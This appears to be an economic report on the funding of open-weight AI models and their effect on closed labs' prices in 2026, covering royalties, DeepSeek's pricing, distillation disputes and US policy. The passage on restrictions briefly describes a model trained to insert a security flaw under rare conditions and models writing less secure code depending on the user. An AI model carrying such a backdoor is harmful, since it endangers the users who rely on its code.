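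A payment like this limits how far competition can lower the price. Suppose running K3 costs a host $7 per million tokens. Without a royalty, competition could push the price down to about $7. A host that owes Moonshot 30% of its revenue has to charge $10 to have $7 left. A closed lab whose model is worth $5 more to customers could then charge up to $15 instead of $12. K3 would still compete with closed models, but it would put less pressure on their prices than a model with no royalty.

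Moonshot's pause in new subscriptions shows why it would want other companies to host K3. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that open weights let a lab use capacity that other companies have already paid for. With a revenue-sharing agreement, Moonshot can also earn money from customers it doesn't have the chips to serve.

K3 requires expensive hardware, so few customers are likely to avoid paying by running it themselves. This makes the license more valuable to Moonshot than one for a small model that runs on a laptop. Alibaba planned a similar arrangement for large commercial users of its open-weight Qwen3.8-Max, according to 吕, so royalties may become more common among the largest Chinese models.

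### DeepSeek's price rises

DeepSeek has used very low prices to attract customers, but it raised them sharply in August 2026. Apidog, a developer-tools company, lists the prices at which DeepSeek launched its V4 models that April. In May, DeepSeek gave V4 customers a permanent 75% discount, which started a price war in China (Jiang, 2026, *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*). By the end of June, it was planning to charge more at busy times.

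The prices that took effect in August went further. They appear below with the earlier ones, in dollars per million tokens written.

| | V4-Pro | V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| At launch in April | 3.48 | 0.28 |
| Just before the August rise | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| Peak hours after the rise | 3.96 | 1.32 |
| Other hours after the rise | 1.98 | 0.66 |

V4-Pro became 4.6 times as expensive at peak hours, mostly because DeepSeek withdrew the discount it had offered in May. The peak price is 14% above the launch price. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* defines peak hours as seven hours of each weekday, during the Chinese working day. A customer who used V4-Pro evenly throughout the week would pay an average of $2.39, less than in April. An American company that used it from nine to five would pay the lower rate of $1.98.

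V4-Flash's price rose more relative to its launch level, to an average of about $0.80 for the same steady use. The steepest rise was for text the system had already processed, which matters to developers who repeatedly send the same long instructions. V4-Pro's peak price for such text rose to 12 times its previous level in yuan, according to *DeepSeek不再白菜价？* (刘, 2026), but was still about 97% lower than the price for new text. One developer complained that DeepSeek was no longer cheap compared with similar models. V4-Pro remained free on DeepSeek's website and app.

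DeepSeek said it changed the prices "to allocate resources more reasonably" (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*). Charging twice as much at busy times makes sense for a company that is short of chips, because some customers will move their work to quieter hours. But a shortage during the Chinese working day doesn't explain why V4-Pro's price more than doubled at other times too. DeepSeek may have been losing money at the old price, or it may have decided that customers would pay more. V4-Pro was still much cheaper than Claude Fable 5, which cost $50 per million output tokens.

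### Whether investors are subsidizing users

A company can subsidize its users by charging less than it costs to serve them, or by charging enough to cover inference but not the training of its next model. DeepSeek and Moonshot do not publish what their tokens cost to produce, and Moonshot's application to list in Hong Kong is confidential, so outsiders can't rule out either kind of subsidy.

Moonshot's paid business is growing. Its annual recurring revenue, or what current sales would bring in over a year, passed $100 million by March 2026 and reached $300 million in June, according to *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). But the May funding round alone was nearly seven times the June figure. If a leading open-weight model costs about $200 million to train, a year of sales at June's rate would cover training for one and a half models, with nothing left for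 inference or staff.

Investors are paying for the rest because they expect much larger sales. In June, Moonshot began its third fundraising round in six months, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Moonshot AI Seeks $30 Billion Value in New Funding Talks* (2026). By September, investors valued the company at $50 billion, about 167 times its annual recurring revenue in June. It hoped to raise another $3 billion by selling shares to the public. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026) attributed the company's plan to list in Hong Kong and Shanghai partly to a need for cash.

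DeepSeek is also preparing to sell shares to the public. High-Flyer could fund it without asking for a quick return, but Rai points out that DeepSeek's founder will now have to consider what outside investors want. The price rises and Moonshot's royalties suggest that both companies are using investors' money to build paid businesses and do not plan to offer cheap models indefinitely.

A closed lab could benefit if this continues, because its rivals would have to charge more. But other hosts can still run the weights DeepSeek has already released, which limits how much DeepSeek can charge for V4-Pro.

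### The distillation dispute

Closed labs accuse Chinese developers of building these free models partly through distillation, which means training them on closed models' answers. Labs often distill their own models into smaller versions, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls the method legitimate in general. Anthropic objects to competitors distilling its Claude models through fraudulent accounts and in violation of its terms.

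In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 such accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude. *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. By that count, DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about 1% of the total. OpenAI separately told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security.

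The US government then took up the accusations. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, issued a memo about distillation in April. On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory that also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies said the six companies had used millions of requests since at least late 2024 to collect billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, in a passage quoted by CyberScoop.

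The Chinese embassy in Washington denied the accusations before the advisory appeared and said that China takes intellectual property seriously, according to TechRadar. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3 had improved because of original changes to its architecture, but Taboga says the company has neither confirmed nor denied that it also used Claude's answers in training. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that the United States has turned a technical dispute into a new round of technology controls because it is uneasy about China's open models. The US government may well have such a motive, but that doesn't show whether the companies collected the answers.

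Anthropic's figures are specific, but Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and no court has tested the figures. They count the answers the companies collected and don't measure how much their models improved. Distillation could have helped with R1, since the advisory gives a starting date of late 2024, but that date doesn't show how much it helped.

### Whether distillation works for long tasks

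Distillation, which trains a student model on a stronger model's answers, may work better for short questions than for long tasks such as writing a large program. The training data may include few examples of how to recover from the student's own mistakes. Once the student makes an unusual mistake, it is in a situation its training didn't cover and is more likely to make another.

Taboga illustrates this with a simple formula. If the student has a probability *ε* of departing from the stronger model's path at each step, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one departure in *T* steps is

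1 − (1 − *ε*)^*T*.

If the student has a 1% chance of departing from the path at each step, its chance of departing at least once is about 10% in a 10-step task, 63% in a 100-step task and 99% in a 500-step task. A departure doesn't always ruin the work, since there may be several good ways to finish it. But a model trained on whole tasks with reinforcement learning has had to deal with the results of its own mistakes, so it should be better at recovering.

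Closed labs can also make distillation harder. Modern models often work through many intermediate steps before they answer, and those steps would be the most useful material for training a student model. A lab can hide or summarize these steps and still give customers the final answer. It can also slow down accounts that seem to be collecting answers automatically. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios argued that models that depend on distillation may not keep their abilities as these defenses improve.

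Distillation could still bring a large benefit despite these obstacles. A developer can use it to give its model a good start, then improve the model through reinforcement learning. The developer can also let its model attempt a task, stop it after a mistake and ask the closed model what to do next. This would provide some of the missing examples of recovering from mistakes, but it would require continued access to the closed model.

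Anthropic said that Moonshot's requests focused on reasoning during long tasks, using software tools, and coding. K3 later did especially well at this kind of work, so Moonshot may have copied those abilities successfully. But if copying alone works poorly for long tasks, K3's second place on the test of office projects suggests that Moonshot also did much effective training of its own. Taboga considers the usefulness of distillation an open question.

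### How closed labs could end up funding free rivals

Answers from a closed model cost much less than the research behind them. If the 16 million exchanges produced an average of 2,000 tokens each and the companies paid $25 per million tokens, the price of Claude Opus 4.8, the answers would have cost $800,000. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and research computing in 2025. The answers might save a competitor some of the work of discovering what a good answer looks like, though they could not replace all of that research.

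A closed lab whose model is distilled subsidizes its rival's development without agreeing to. Suppose the lab spends $100 million teaching a model to complete long coding tasks. A rival could reach a similar level for $60 million on its own, or for $20 million by distilling the lab's model and training further, which saves it $40 million. If the rival releases its model for free, the lab may lose some of the customers whose payments were supposed to recover the $100 million.

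The closed lab's loss depends on how many customers leave and how soon, so it may be larger or smaller than the $40 million its rival saves. If the rival would have produced the same model six months later without distillation, the closed lab loses only the extra sales it would have made in those six months. Counting all the revenue closed labs lose to Chinese models would therefore greatly overstate the effect of distillation.

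A rival that depends on distillation needs closed labs to keep making better models. If competition from free models reduced the labs' income so much that they slowed their research, the rival would have less to copy and would have to fund more research itself. This gives closed labs some protection in the long run, but it doesn't recover the income they have already lost.

Closed labs can respond by spending more on detecting suspicious accounts. Some of this work may also help them find people who use their models for cyberattacks or other harm. The rest protects their income, and the staff who do it have less time for alignment research.

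## Open models funded by Nvidia, the United States and smaller states

Nvidia makes the chips that run most AI models, so a good free model usually increases Nvidia's sales no matter who trained it. Alibaba gains most from Qwen when users run it on computers rented from Alibaba. Nvidia also gains when they rent from Amazon or Microsoft, because those companies buy its chips.

### What Nvidia spends on open models

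Nemotron is Nvidia's main family of language models. Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June 2026, has about 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion for each token. Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026) gave it 47.7 on an index of abilities, more than any other American open-weight model but less than the 53.9 of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. The strongest closed model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 61, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra becomes the smartest open US model*. The scale seems to have changed by July, when a score of 57 put Kimi K3 about level with Opus 4.8, so the June scores are useful only for comparing models with each other.

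Nvidia also discloses much of how it trains these models. In March, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Nemotron 3 Super at 83 on a separate openness index, behind only models from Ai2 and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi.

Nvidia's spending on open models is hard to establish. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* reported, based on a securities filing and interviews with executives, that Nvidia would spend $26 billion on them over five years. But the $26 billion consists of agreements to rent cloud computing through 2031, according to *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models*. The computing will support Nvidia's research generally and DGX Cloud, a service it sells, so open models will probably receive only part of it.

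Poolside, an American startup, developed software for building AI models, which it called a model factory. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion to license the software, offered jobs to 109 Poolside employees and invested another $1 billion in the company, according to a letter to Poolside's investors reported in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026). The license is non-exclusive, so Poolside can keep using the software. Nvidia wants it for an open-weight model that can compete with DeepSeek and Kimi K3, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Nvidia's $6b open-weight push highlights China's AI pressure* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

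Six billion dollars is 30 times the estimated cost of training a leading open-weight model, but only about a week of Nvidia's revenue. If Nvidia keeps 75 cents of gross profit from each additional dollar of sales, the license would pay for itself by generating $8 billion of extra sales, about 2.4% of a year's revenue at the rate of early 2026.

The next models are due in 2027. On December 1, 2026, Nvidia announced Nemotron 4 Super, which it says will produce tokens up to five times as fast. Companies including Mistral, Perplexity, Databricks and CrowdStrike are helping to develop the family, according to *英伟达发布 Nemotron 4 Super 开源模型* (杨, 2026). They contribute data and expertise, which makes this the kind of consortium that Lerner and Tirole thought would limit free-riding. Making the models efficient is a commercial risk for Nvidia, because if a task needs a fifth of the computing it needed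 before, customers have to run more than five times as many tasks before they need more chips.

### Where Nvidia's interests differ from the country's

In July 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promoted an industry letter that presented open models as a national cause. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that the United States will lead in AI if its factories, hospitals and farms use the technology widely, even if one company has the best model. That argument suits Nvidia, because when an Ohio manufacturer adapts Nemotron to inspect parts, an American model gains a user and Nvidia may sell more chips.

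If the manufacturer chooses Kimi K3 instead, the United States gains less, but Nvidia can still sell the chips, and may sell more of them because K3 is about five times the size of Nemotron 3 Ultra. Huang dismissed worries about Chinese models by saying that "open-source models that are excellent should be used" (quoted in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*). The letter doesn't mention China, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* pointed out.

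Nvidia has a commercial reason to prefer American models. Chinese labs increasingly design their models for Chinese chips, and a popular model that ran best on Huawei's hardware would help Huawei win customers from Nvidia. Nemotron can help Nvidia attract customers instead, because Nvidia recommends running Nemotron 3 Ultra in NVFP4, a compressed number format that its newest chips process directly.

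The conflict is sharpest over exports, where Nvidia loses Chinese customers because of US controls. In November 2026 the government also required overseas data centers serving Chinese companies to identify their users, and added licensing requirements for chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). Huang had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

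Nvidia also has to consider the closed labs, which buy or rent huge numbers of its chips. In 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and a strong free model could make that stake less valuable. But Anthropic also uses chips designed by Google and Amazon. If a few labs bought most of the world's AI computing, they could bargain with Nvidia or switch to other suppliers. Thousands of smaller companies running open models would have less bargaining power.

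A Chinese analyst quoted by Tao called the Poolside deal defensive and predicted that Nvidia might lose interest once Chinese competition eases. That is possible, but Nvidia would still benefit from having many customers. It also has little revenue from models to protect, unlike Meta after it began selling access to Muse.

### What the US government pays for

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 endorsed open models, saying they had "geostrategic value" because companies and researchers around the world might adopt them as standards. It left the decision to release a model to the developer and proposed ways to make open development easier, such as giving startups and academics better access to large-scale computing. It did not set aside money to train a frontier open-weight model.

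The largest specific grant came the next month, when the National Science Foundation promised Ai2 $75 million for a five-year project to build open models for scientists. Nvidia added $77 million, much of it in hardware. The project will release training data and code as well as weights, which makes it more useful to safety researchers than most open-weight releases. But the combined $152 million would not pay for training one leading open-weight model in 2026.

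The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models that Lambert started, counted about 20 US labs that had released good models by November 2025, roughly as many as in China. Many of the American models were smaller and had more restrictive licenses, so they had less influence.

The Energy Department has since started the Genesis Open Models Initiative to promote open-weight models. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues for much more funding through an advance market commitment, in which the government would promise to pay any American lab whose open model met set standards for performance and safety. The government would pay nothing if no lab succeeded.

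No lab will build a model for profit if it costs $500 million to develop and will earn $300 million from hosting and support. If a lab has a 60% chance of meeting the government's standards, the government would have to promise a payment of at least $333 million, since 60% of that covers the $200 million shortfall. Hedlin thinks the total commitment should be tens of billions of dollars. He also wants some agencies to prefer open models when they buy AI, which would take sales directly from closed labs.

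The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a way for the United States to get open models without paying for them. Closed labs have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against threats such as distillation. Under the proposal, a lab that accepted this protection would have to release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent tests. Developers could then plan around future American releases instead of building on Qwen or DeepSeek. A closed lab would join only if the protection was worth more than the sales it expected to lose.

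### OpenAI's partial answer

After DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had been on the "wrong side of history" about open source. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Their Apache license lets anyone host them without paying OpenAI.

The larger model was good enough to replace some of OpenAI's paid services, but not the best ones. It beat the company's o3-mini but trailed its o4-mini and o3 in tests by Artificial Analysis, quoted by Willison (2025). It was also less capable than DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, although small enough to run on a single H100 chip. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5 as a closed model. This fits Qiu and colleagues' prediction that developers will release only their weaker models openly.

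Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI retrained it to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, to learn what a malicious user might do with the weights. The retrained version still fell short of o3. OpenAI would have had less reason to do this safety work for a model it could monitor and withdraw. The release therefore added to one kind of safety spending, though it also gave some of OpenAI's customers a free alternative.

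OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b soon fell behind. In June 2026 it scored 33 on the index where Kimi K2.6 scored 54, and Artificial Analysis listed no stronger open model from OpenAI.

### The dispute over banning Chinese models

Kimi K3's release on July 16, 2026 revived an argument within the US government over restricting Chinese models. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration might ban advanced ones. One of several restrictions officials had considered the year before would have put Chinese labs on the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist, effectively cutting off American access without a license. Another would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who worried about slowing innovation had blocked these plans,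 but some of them had since left.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". A source told Axios that leading labs or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models every three to five months. The source was anonymous and did not name the labs, so the claim is weak evidence against any one of them.

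The industry letter followed on July 24, with 25 signatories including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM. It urged the government not to restrict open models prematurely and to pay for more computing and shared training data. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign at first, and The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that they would gain most from restrictions on open models. But OpenAI and Google signed that weekend, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reported more than 270 signatories by August 3. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

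| Company | Position | Main commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Signed the letter | Sells chips for open and closed models |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Signed | Rent out computing, and also sell closed labs' models |
| Meta | Signed | Sells advertising and access to its own models |
| OpenAI and Google | Signed two days late | Sell closed models; Google also rents out computing |
| Anthropic | Opposed a ban but did not sign | Sells closed models |

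#### The case for restrictions

A company that uses a Chinese model to write software or operate its computers gives the model considerable power over the company's systems. The developer could have trained the model to insert a security flaw under rare conditions, and nobody can yet reliably rule this out by inspecting its billions of parameters. Running the model on American servers keeps the company's data out of China but doesn't remove a flaw in the weights. The Manhattan Institute reports that several Chinese models write less secure code depending on who the user is. This doesn't prove that anyone planted the weakness, but insecure code would put a user such as a hospital at risk whether or not it was deliberate.

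Supporters of restrictions also compare free Chinese models to dumping, which means selling goods abroad below cost to drive competitors out of business. They worry that if American developers went out of business, American companies would depend on Chinese labs for new models, and those labs could then stop releasing them. The proposed Chinese export controls make this worry more plausible.

#### The case against a ban

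A ban would mainly affect people who obey it, because a criminal could still download K3 from a server abroad, while an American bank would have to choose a more expensive model. Shao and Graylin (2026) argue in *Has the AI race shifted* that foreign competitors would still have the cheaper model, so a ban would hurt the United States more than China.

The industry letter also makes a security argument, that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use and that outside researchers can find faults in open models that they could not find through an API. British and American government testers found that K3's hacking abilities were significantly below those of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). That is fairly reassuring, but Hedlin cites an estimate from Britain's AI Security Institute that leading open models were only four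 to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking, so the reassurance may not last long.

The government could also restrict Chinese models without banning them. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests requiring any model, Chinese or American, to pass safety tests before companies can sell access to it in the United States. Federal agencies could keep Chinese models out of sensitive systems while other users remained free to use them.

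#### What a ban would be worth to closed labs

If the government banned Chinese open models, closed labs could raise their prices, but competition from the remaining open models would limit the increase. In the earlier example, the closed lab could charge at most $4 per million tokens because a host sold an open model for $1. If that open model were Chinese and banned, and the best American one also sold for $1 but was worth $2 less to the customer, the closed lab could charge up to $6.

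If Nvidia or Meta released an American model as good as the banned one, the limit would return to $4. How much a ban helps closed labs therefore depends on how far Chinese open models are ahead of American ones. Nvidia's spending could eventually cost closed labs more than K3 did, because the labs could not ask the government to ban an American model on grounds of foreign control.

### Anthropic's reply

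Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a reply on July 27. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that a ban on their use by American businesses would protect US labs from competition but would do little about the dangers that worried him most.

His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military superiority or repression. Such a government could train the model in secret, so it hardly matters whether American companies use its free models. He also worries that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or that the models will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights can increase these risks because developers can't monitor how people use the models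 or withdraw them after release. But he doesn't expect a ban to stop criminals, since they are unlikely to be "legitimate US businesses".

Amodei instead proposed that the government stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, crack down on smuggling, and deter industrial-scale distillation. He also proposed mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker models from startups and universities.

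Amodei disagreed with the letter most strongly about defense. A security team can sometimes repair a software flaw soon after an AI model finds it. A vaccine against a new virus takes much longer to develop, produce and distribute, so giving attackers and defenders the same biology model might favor the attackers. The letter's cybersecurity example doesn't cover this case. But Amodei described the biological danger as a worry, not a measured result, so he wants testing to settle the question.

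All three measures could also help Anthropic commercially. Chinese labs with fewer chips and less access to Claude's answers would probably release weaker models. Mandatory testing would cost open developers money, and a strict test might effectively ban the strongest open models. For example, if a test required models to stay safe after retraining, an open model might fail, while an equally capable closed model could pass because nobody outside the lab can retrain it freely. Whether this would be unfair depends on how much harm the open model could do.

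Still, Amodei publicly argued against a ban on Chinese models, even though a ban would have quickly helped Anthropic's sales. He had also called for chip controls long before K3. Both Anthropic and the letter's signatories would profit from the policies they recommend, so his arguments should be judged on the evidence about risk.

### What the government has decided

The administration has not banned Chinese open models. Before K3 appeared, an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). During the July dispute, officials defended open models and small-scale distillation but called covert, industrial-scale distillation theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions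 and Entity List designations would be "on the table".

In August the White House adopted a voluntary framework under which companies can submit closed models for government review before release. The framework explicitly leaves open models unrestricted once developers have released them. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the question of Chinese models was still "far from resolved".

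As of mid-October, the US government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). Zhou describes a more limited approach that combines procurement bans, technical defenses at the closed labs and support for American open models. The September advisory on distillation did not ban the use of models from the companies it named.

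Of Amodei's three measures, the government has gone furthest on chips, with November's rule on overseas data centers. It has mostly warned and threatened over distillation, and the August framework made testing voluntary. American companies can still host K3 if they accept Moonshot's terms, so closed labs have received little protection from competition from K3.

### States that want their own models

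Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and South Korea have also paid for open models, mainly to reduce their dependence on American and Chinese companies. Their budgets are much smaller than Nvidia's, and most of their models have been well behind the frontier.

| Program | Public resources | What others can download | Distance from the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland: Apertus | About 6 million chip-hours for the 70-billion-parameter model | Weights, code, data-preparation tools and intermediate versions | About level with a Llama model from 14 months earlier |
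| Emirates: Falcon 180B | About 7 million chip-hours | Weights, with limits on hosting | Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 |
| Emirates: K2 Think | No public total | Weights, code and training data | Strong at mathematics for its size, but its tests were disputed |
| South Korea: sovereign model program | About $390 million, shared by several teams | Weights of the main first-round models | About two-thirds of the leaders' index score in January 2026 |

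#### Switzerland

Two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the country's national supercomputing center and released it in September 2025. They trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages and left out websites whose owners had asked AI developers not to collect their pages. Anyone can reconstruct the training data, which isn't possible with most companies' open-weight models.

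Training the larger Apertus model took about 6 million chip-hours, which would have cost about $12 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. OpenAI used only about 2.1 million chip-hours for gpt-oss-120b, which was considerably more capable. The types of chip differed, but computing time alone doesn't explain the gap in capability. OpenAI also had years of private research, better-paid staff and its own stronger models to learn from.

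#### The United Arab Emirates

The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research center in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 40B in 2023. It first asked commercial users for 10% of their revenue above $1 million, then dropped the royalty within days. Falcon 180B followed in September and was one of the strongest open models of its time, but its license barred companies from selling it as a hosted service without permission. The restriction prevented competition among hosts, which would have put the most pressure on closed labs' prices. The institute's later Falcon models were much smaller.

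The Emirati university MBZUAI released K2 Think (unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2) in September 2025. It had only 32 billion parameters, but the university said it could compete with much larger models at mathematical reasoning. Researchers at ETH Zurich objected that some of the test problems had appeared in its training data. K2 Think was built on Alibaba's Qwen, so the Emirates had gained a good model but still depended on Chinese research. In January 2026 the university released a new version based on a model it had trained itself.

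#### South Korea

South Korea has been stricter about independence. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver, LG, SK Telecom, NC AI and the startup Upstage, to compete for 530 billion won of support, mostly in computing power and data. The ministry planned to eliminate teams in stages and wanted models that performed at least 95% as well as the world's leading models. In January 2026 it dropped Naver, one of the country's largest technology companies, partly because Naver's model included a component from Qwen.

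LG's K-EXAONE did best in the first round, scoring 32 on the Artificial Analysis index when the leading closed models scored about 50. Its score was close to gpt-oss-120b's, which was a good result for a program less than six months old but far from the 95% target.

#### Whether these models affect closed labs' prices

None of these models was strong enough to put much pressure on closed labs' prices in 2026. A customer who wants a free model can choose Qwen, DeepSeek or Nemotron, and the best available alternative limits what a closed lab can charge. For example, if Apertus costs $1 to host and a customer would pay $8 more for a closed model's extra quality, competition from Apertus alone would let the closed lab charge up to $9. If a Chinese model already limits the price to $4, Apertus makes no difference.

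Closed labs can still lose particular sales to these programs. A Korean ministry may have to use a Korean model for security reasons, and a Swiss hospital may choose Apertus because it can find out what data the model was trained on. These customers would not switch back just because a closed lab cut its price. But governments fund the programs to give such users a domestic option, and a model can provide that even if hardly anyone uses it abroad.

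Nvidia also gains from these programs. Switzerland trained Apertus on Nvidia chips, the Emirates rented them from Amazon for Falcon 180B, and South Korea agreed in October 2025 to a plan for more than 260,000 across government and industry. A state that pays for its own model becomes less dependent on foreign AI labs, but it usually still depends on Nvidia, an American company, for chips.

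## The price cuts of 2026 and the accounts of closed labs

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and that of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. Both are cheaper versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Anthropic dropped a planned price rise for Sonnet 5, a mid-priced Claude model. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) connects these decisions to cheaper Chinese models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which anyone can download.

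A lower price doesn't always mean a lower margin, because the lab may have found a cheaper way to run the model. If the margin did fall, competition from another closed lab may have been the cause.

### Why prices fell

GLM-5.2 cost $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $10 for Sonnet 5. An entrepreneur in Los Angeles who ran GLM-5.2 on a local server told Liu that it matched Claude for about 70% of his daily work. Many customers had reason to look for savings. An AI consultant's client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

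Few large companies had switched to open models, however. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026), PwC's chief AI engineer said that clients often asked about open models but that he didn't see them in use at scale. An economist at Ramp, which manages companies' expenses, called the growth in spending on open models "marginal but meaningful".

Free models can still lower prices by giving customers who stay with closed labs a reason to ask for a discount. The chief executive of Smartsheet, a software company, told Kulp that most software vendors were probably considering open models as a hedge against price changes.

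Closed labs were also competing with one another. The American lab xAI charged $6 per million output tokens for Grok 4.5, so Sonnet 5 would have had a cheaper rival even without GLM-5.2. OpenAI's cuts could win customers from Anthropic as well as from Chinese labs. In mid-August, Luna was the third most used model on OpenRouter and Claude Opus 5 was ninth, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. Many companies use both labs' models and move work between them after each new release.

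Some of this competition has little to do with price. Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

Serving costs are the hardest influence to measure. A lab spends less per token when it answers many requests together, because its chips can read the model's weights from memory once for the whole group. PitchBook points out that a price cut reduces gross margin unless better hardware or fuller use of the chips offsets it. OpenAI doesn't publish what Luna costs to run, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 80% cut came from savings. But if OpenAI still earns anything on each token, Luna must cost less than a fifth of its old price to run.

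### How much more a lab must sell

Suppose a lab charges $1.00 for a unit of tokens that costs $0.50 to serve. If it cuts the price by 20%, its gross profit per unit falls from $0.50 to $0.30. It must then sell two thirds more tokens to earn the same gross profit. Lower serving costs reduce the extra sales it needs.

| | Price | Serving cost | Profit per unit | Sales needed to restore gross profit |
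|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | |
| 20% price cut | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.67 times as many |
| 20% price cut, costs fall 20% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.25 times as many |
| 20% price cut, costs fall 40% | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | The same number |
| 80% price cut | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.30 | No number is enough |

The lab also needs chips to serve the extra customers. If it has to rent them at short notice, each additional unit might cost 0.70 instead of 0.50. After a 20% price cut, the lab would earn 0.30 on each unit it already sold but only 0.10 on each new one, so its sales would have to triple to make the same profit as before. A chip shortage can therefore make a price cut much more expensive, even when demand is high.

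### What happened to usage

Taboga estimated how much of OpenRouter's traffic went to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models (trillions of tokens) | Four labs' closed models (trillions of tokens) | Four labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| January 19, 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| July 20, 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

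The four labs' share fell by nearly two thirds while their volume grew almost fortyfold. The whole market grew even faster.

Nearly all of the fall in share came in 2026. DeepSeek released R1 on the first day of the first week in the table, and a year later the share was only two percentage points lower. K3 can't explain much of the fall either, since Moonshot announced it only four days before the last week began. DeepSeek's V4 models, which appeared in April, fit the timing better. The other 77% of traffic in July included closed models from smaller companies as well as free models.

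If the four labs had kept 64% of the traffic, they would have processed 37 trillion tokens in that July week instead of 13 trillion. Their lost sales were smaller than this gap of 24 trillion tokens, since customers did some of the work only because it was cheap. A developer who pays $20 a month for an open model to check every change to a program might not do it for $160.

OpenRouter also handles a small part of the market. Closed models there cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens in 2025. At that price, the four labs' July traffic would have brought in about $1.3 billion a year, and even at $10 per million tokens, only about $7 billion. Sacra estimated that Anthropic alone was earning at a rate of $65 billion a year that month.

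Its users, mostly developers, can also switch models more easily than the many businesses that buy Claude or GPT by subscription or through a cloud provider.

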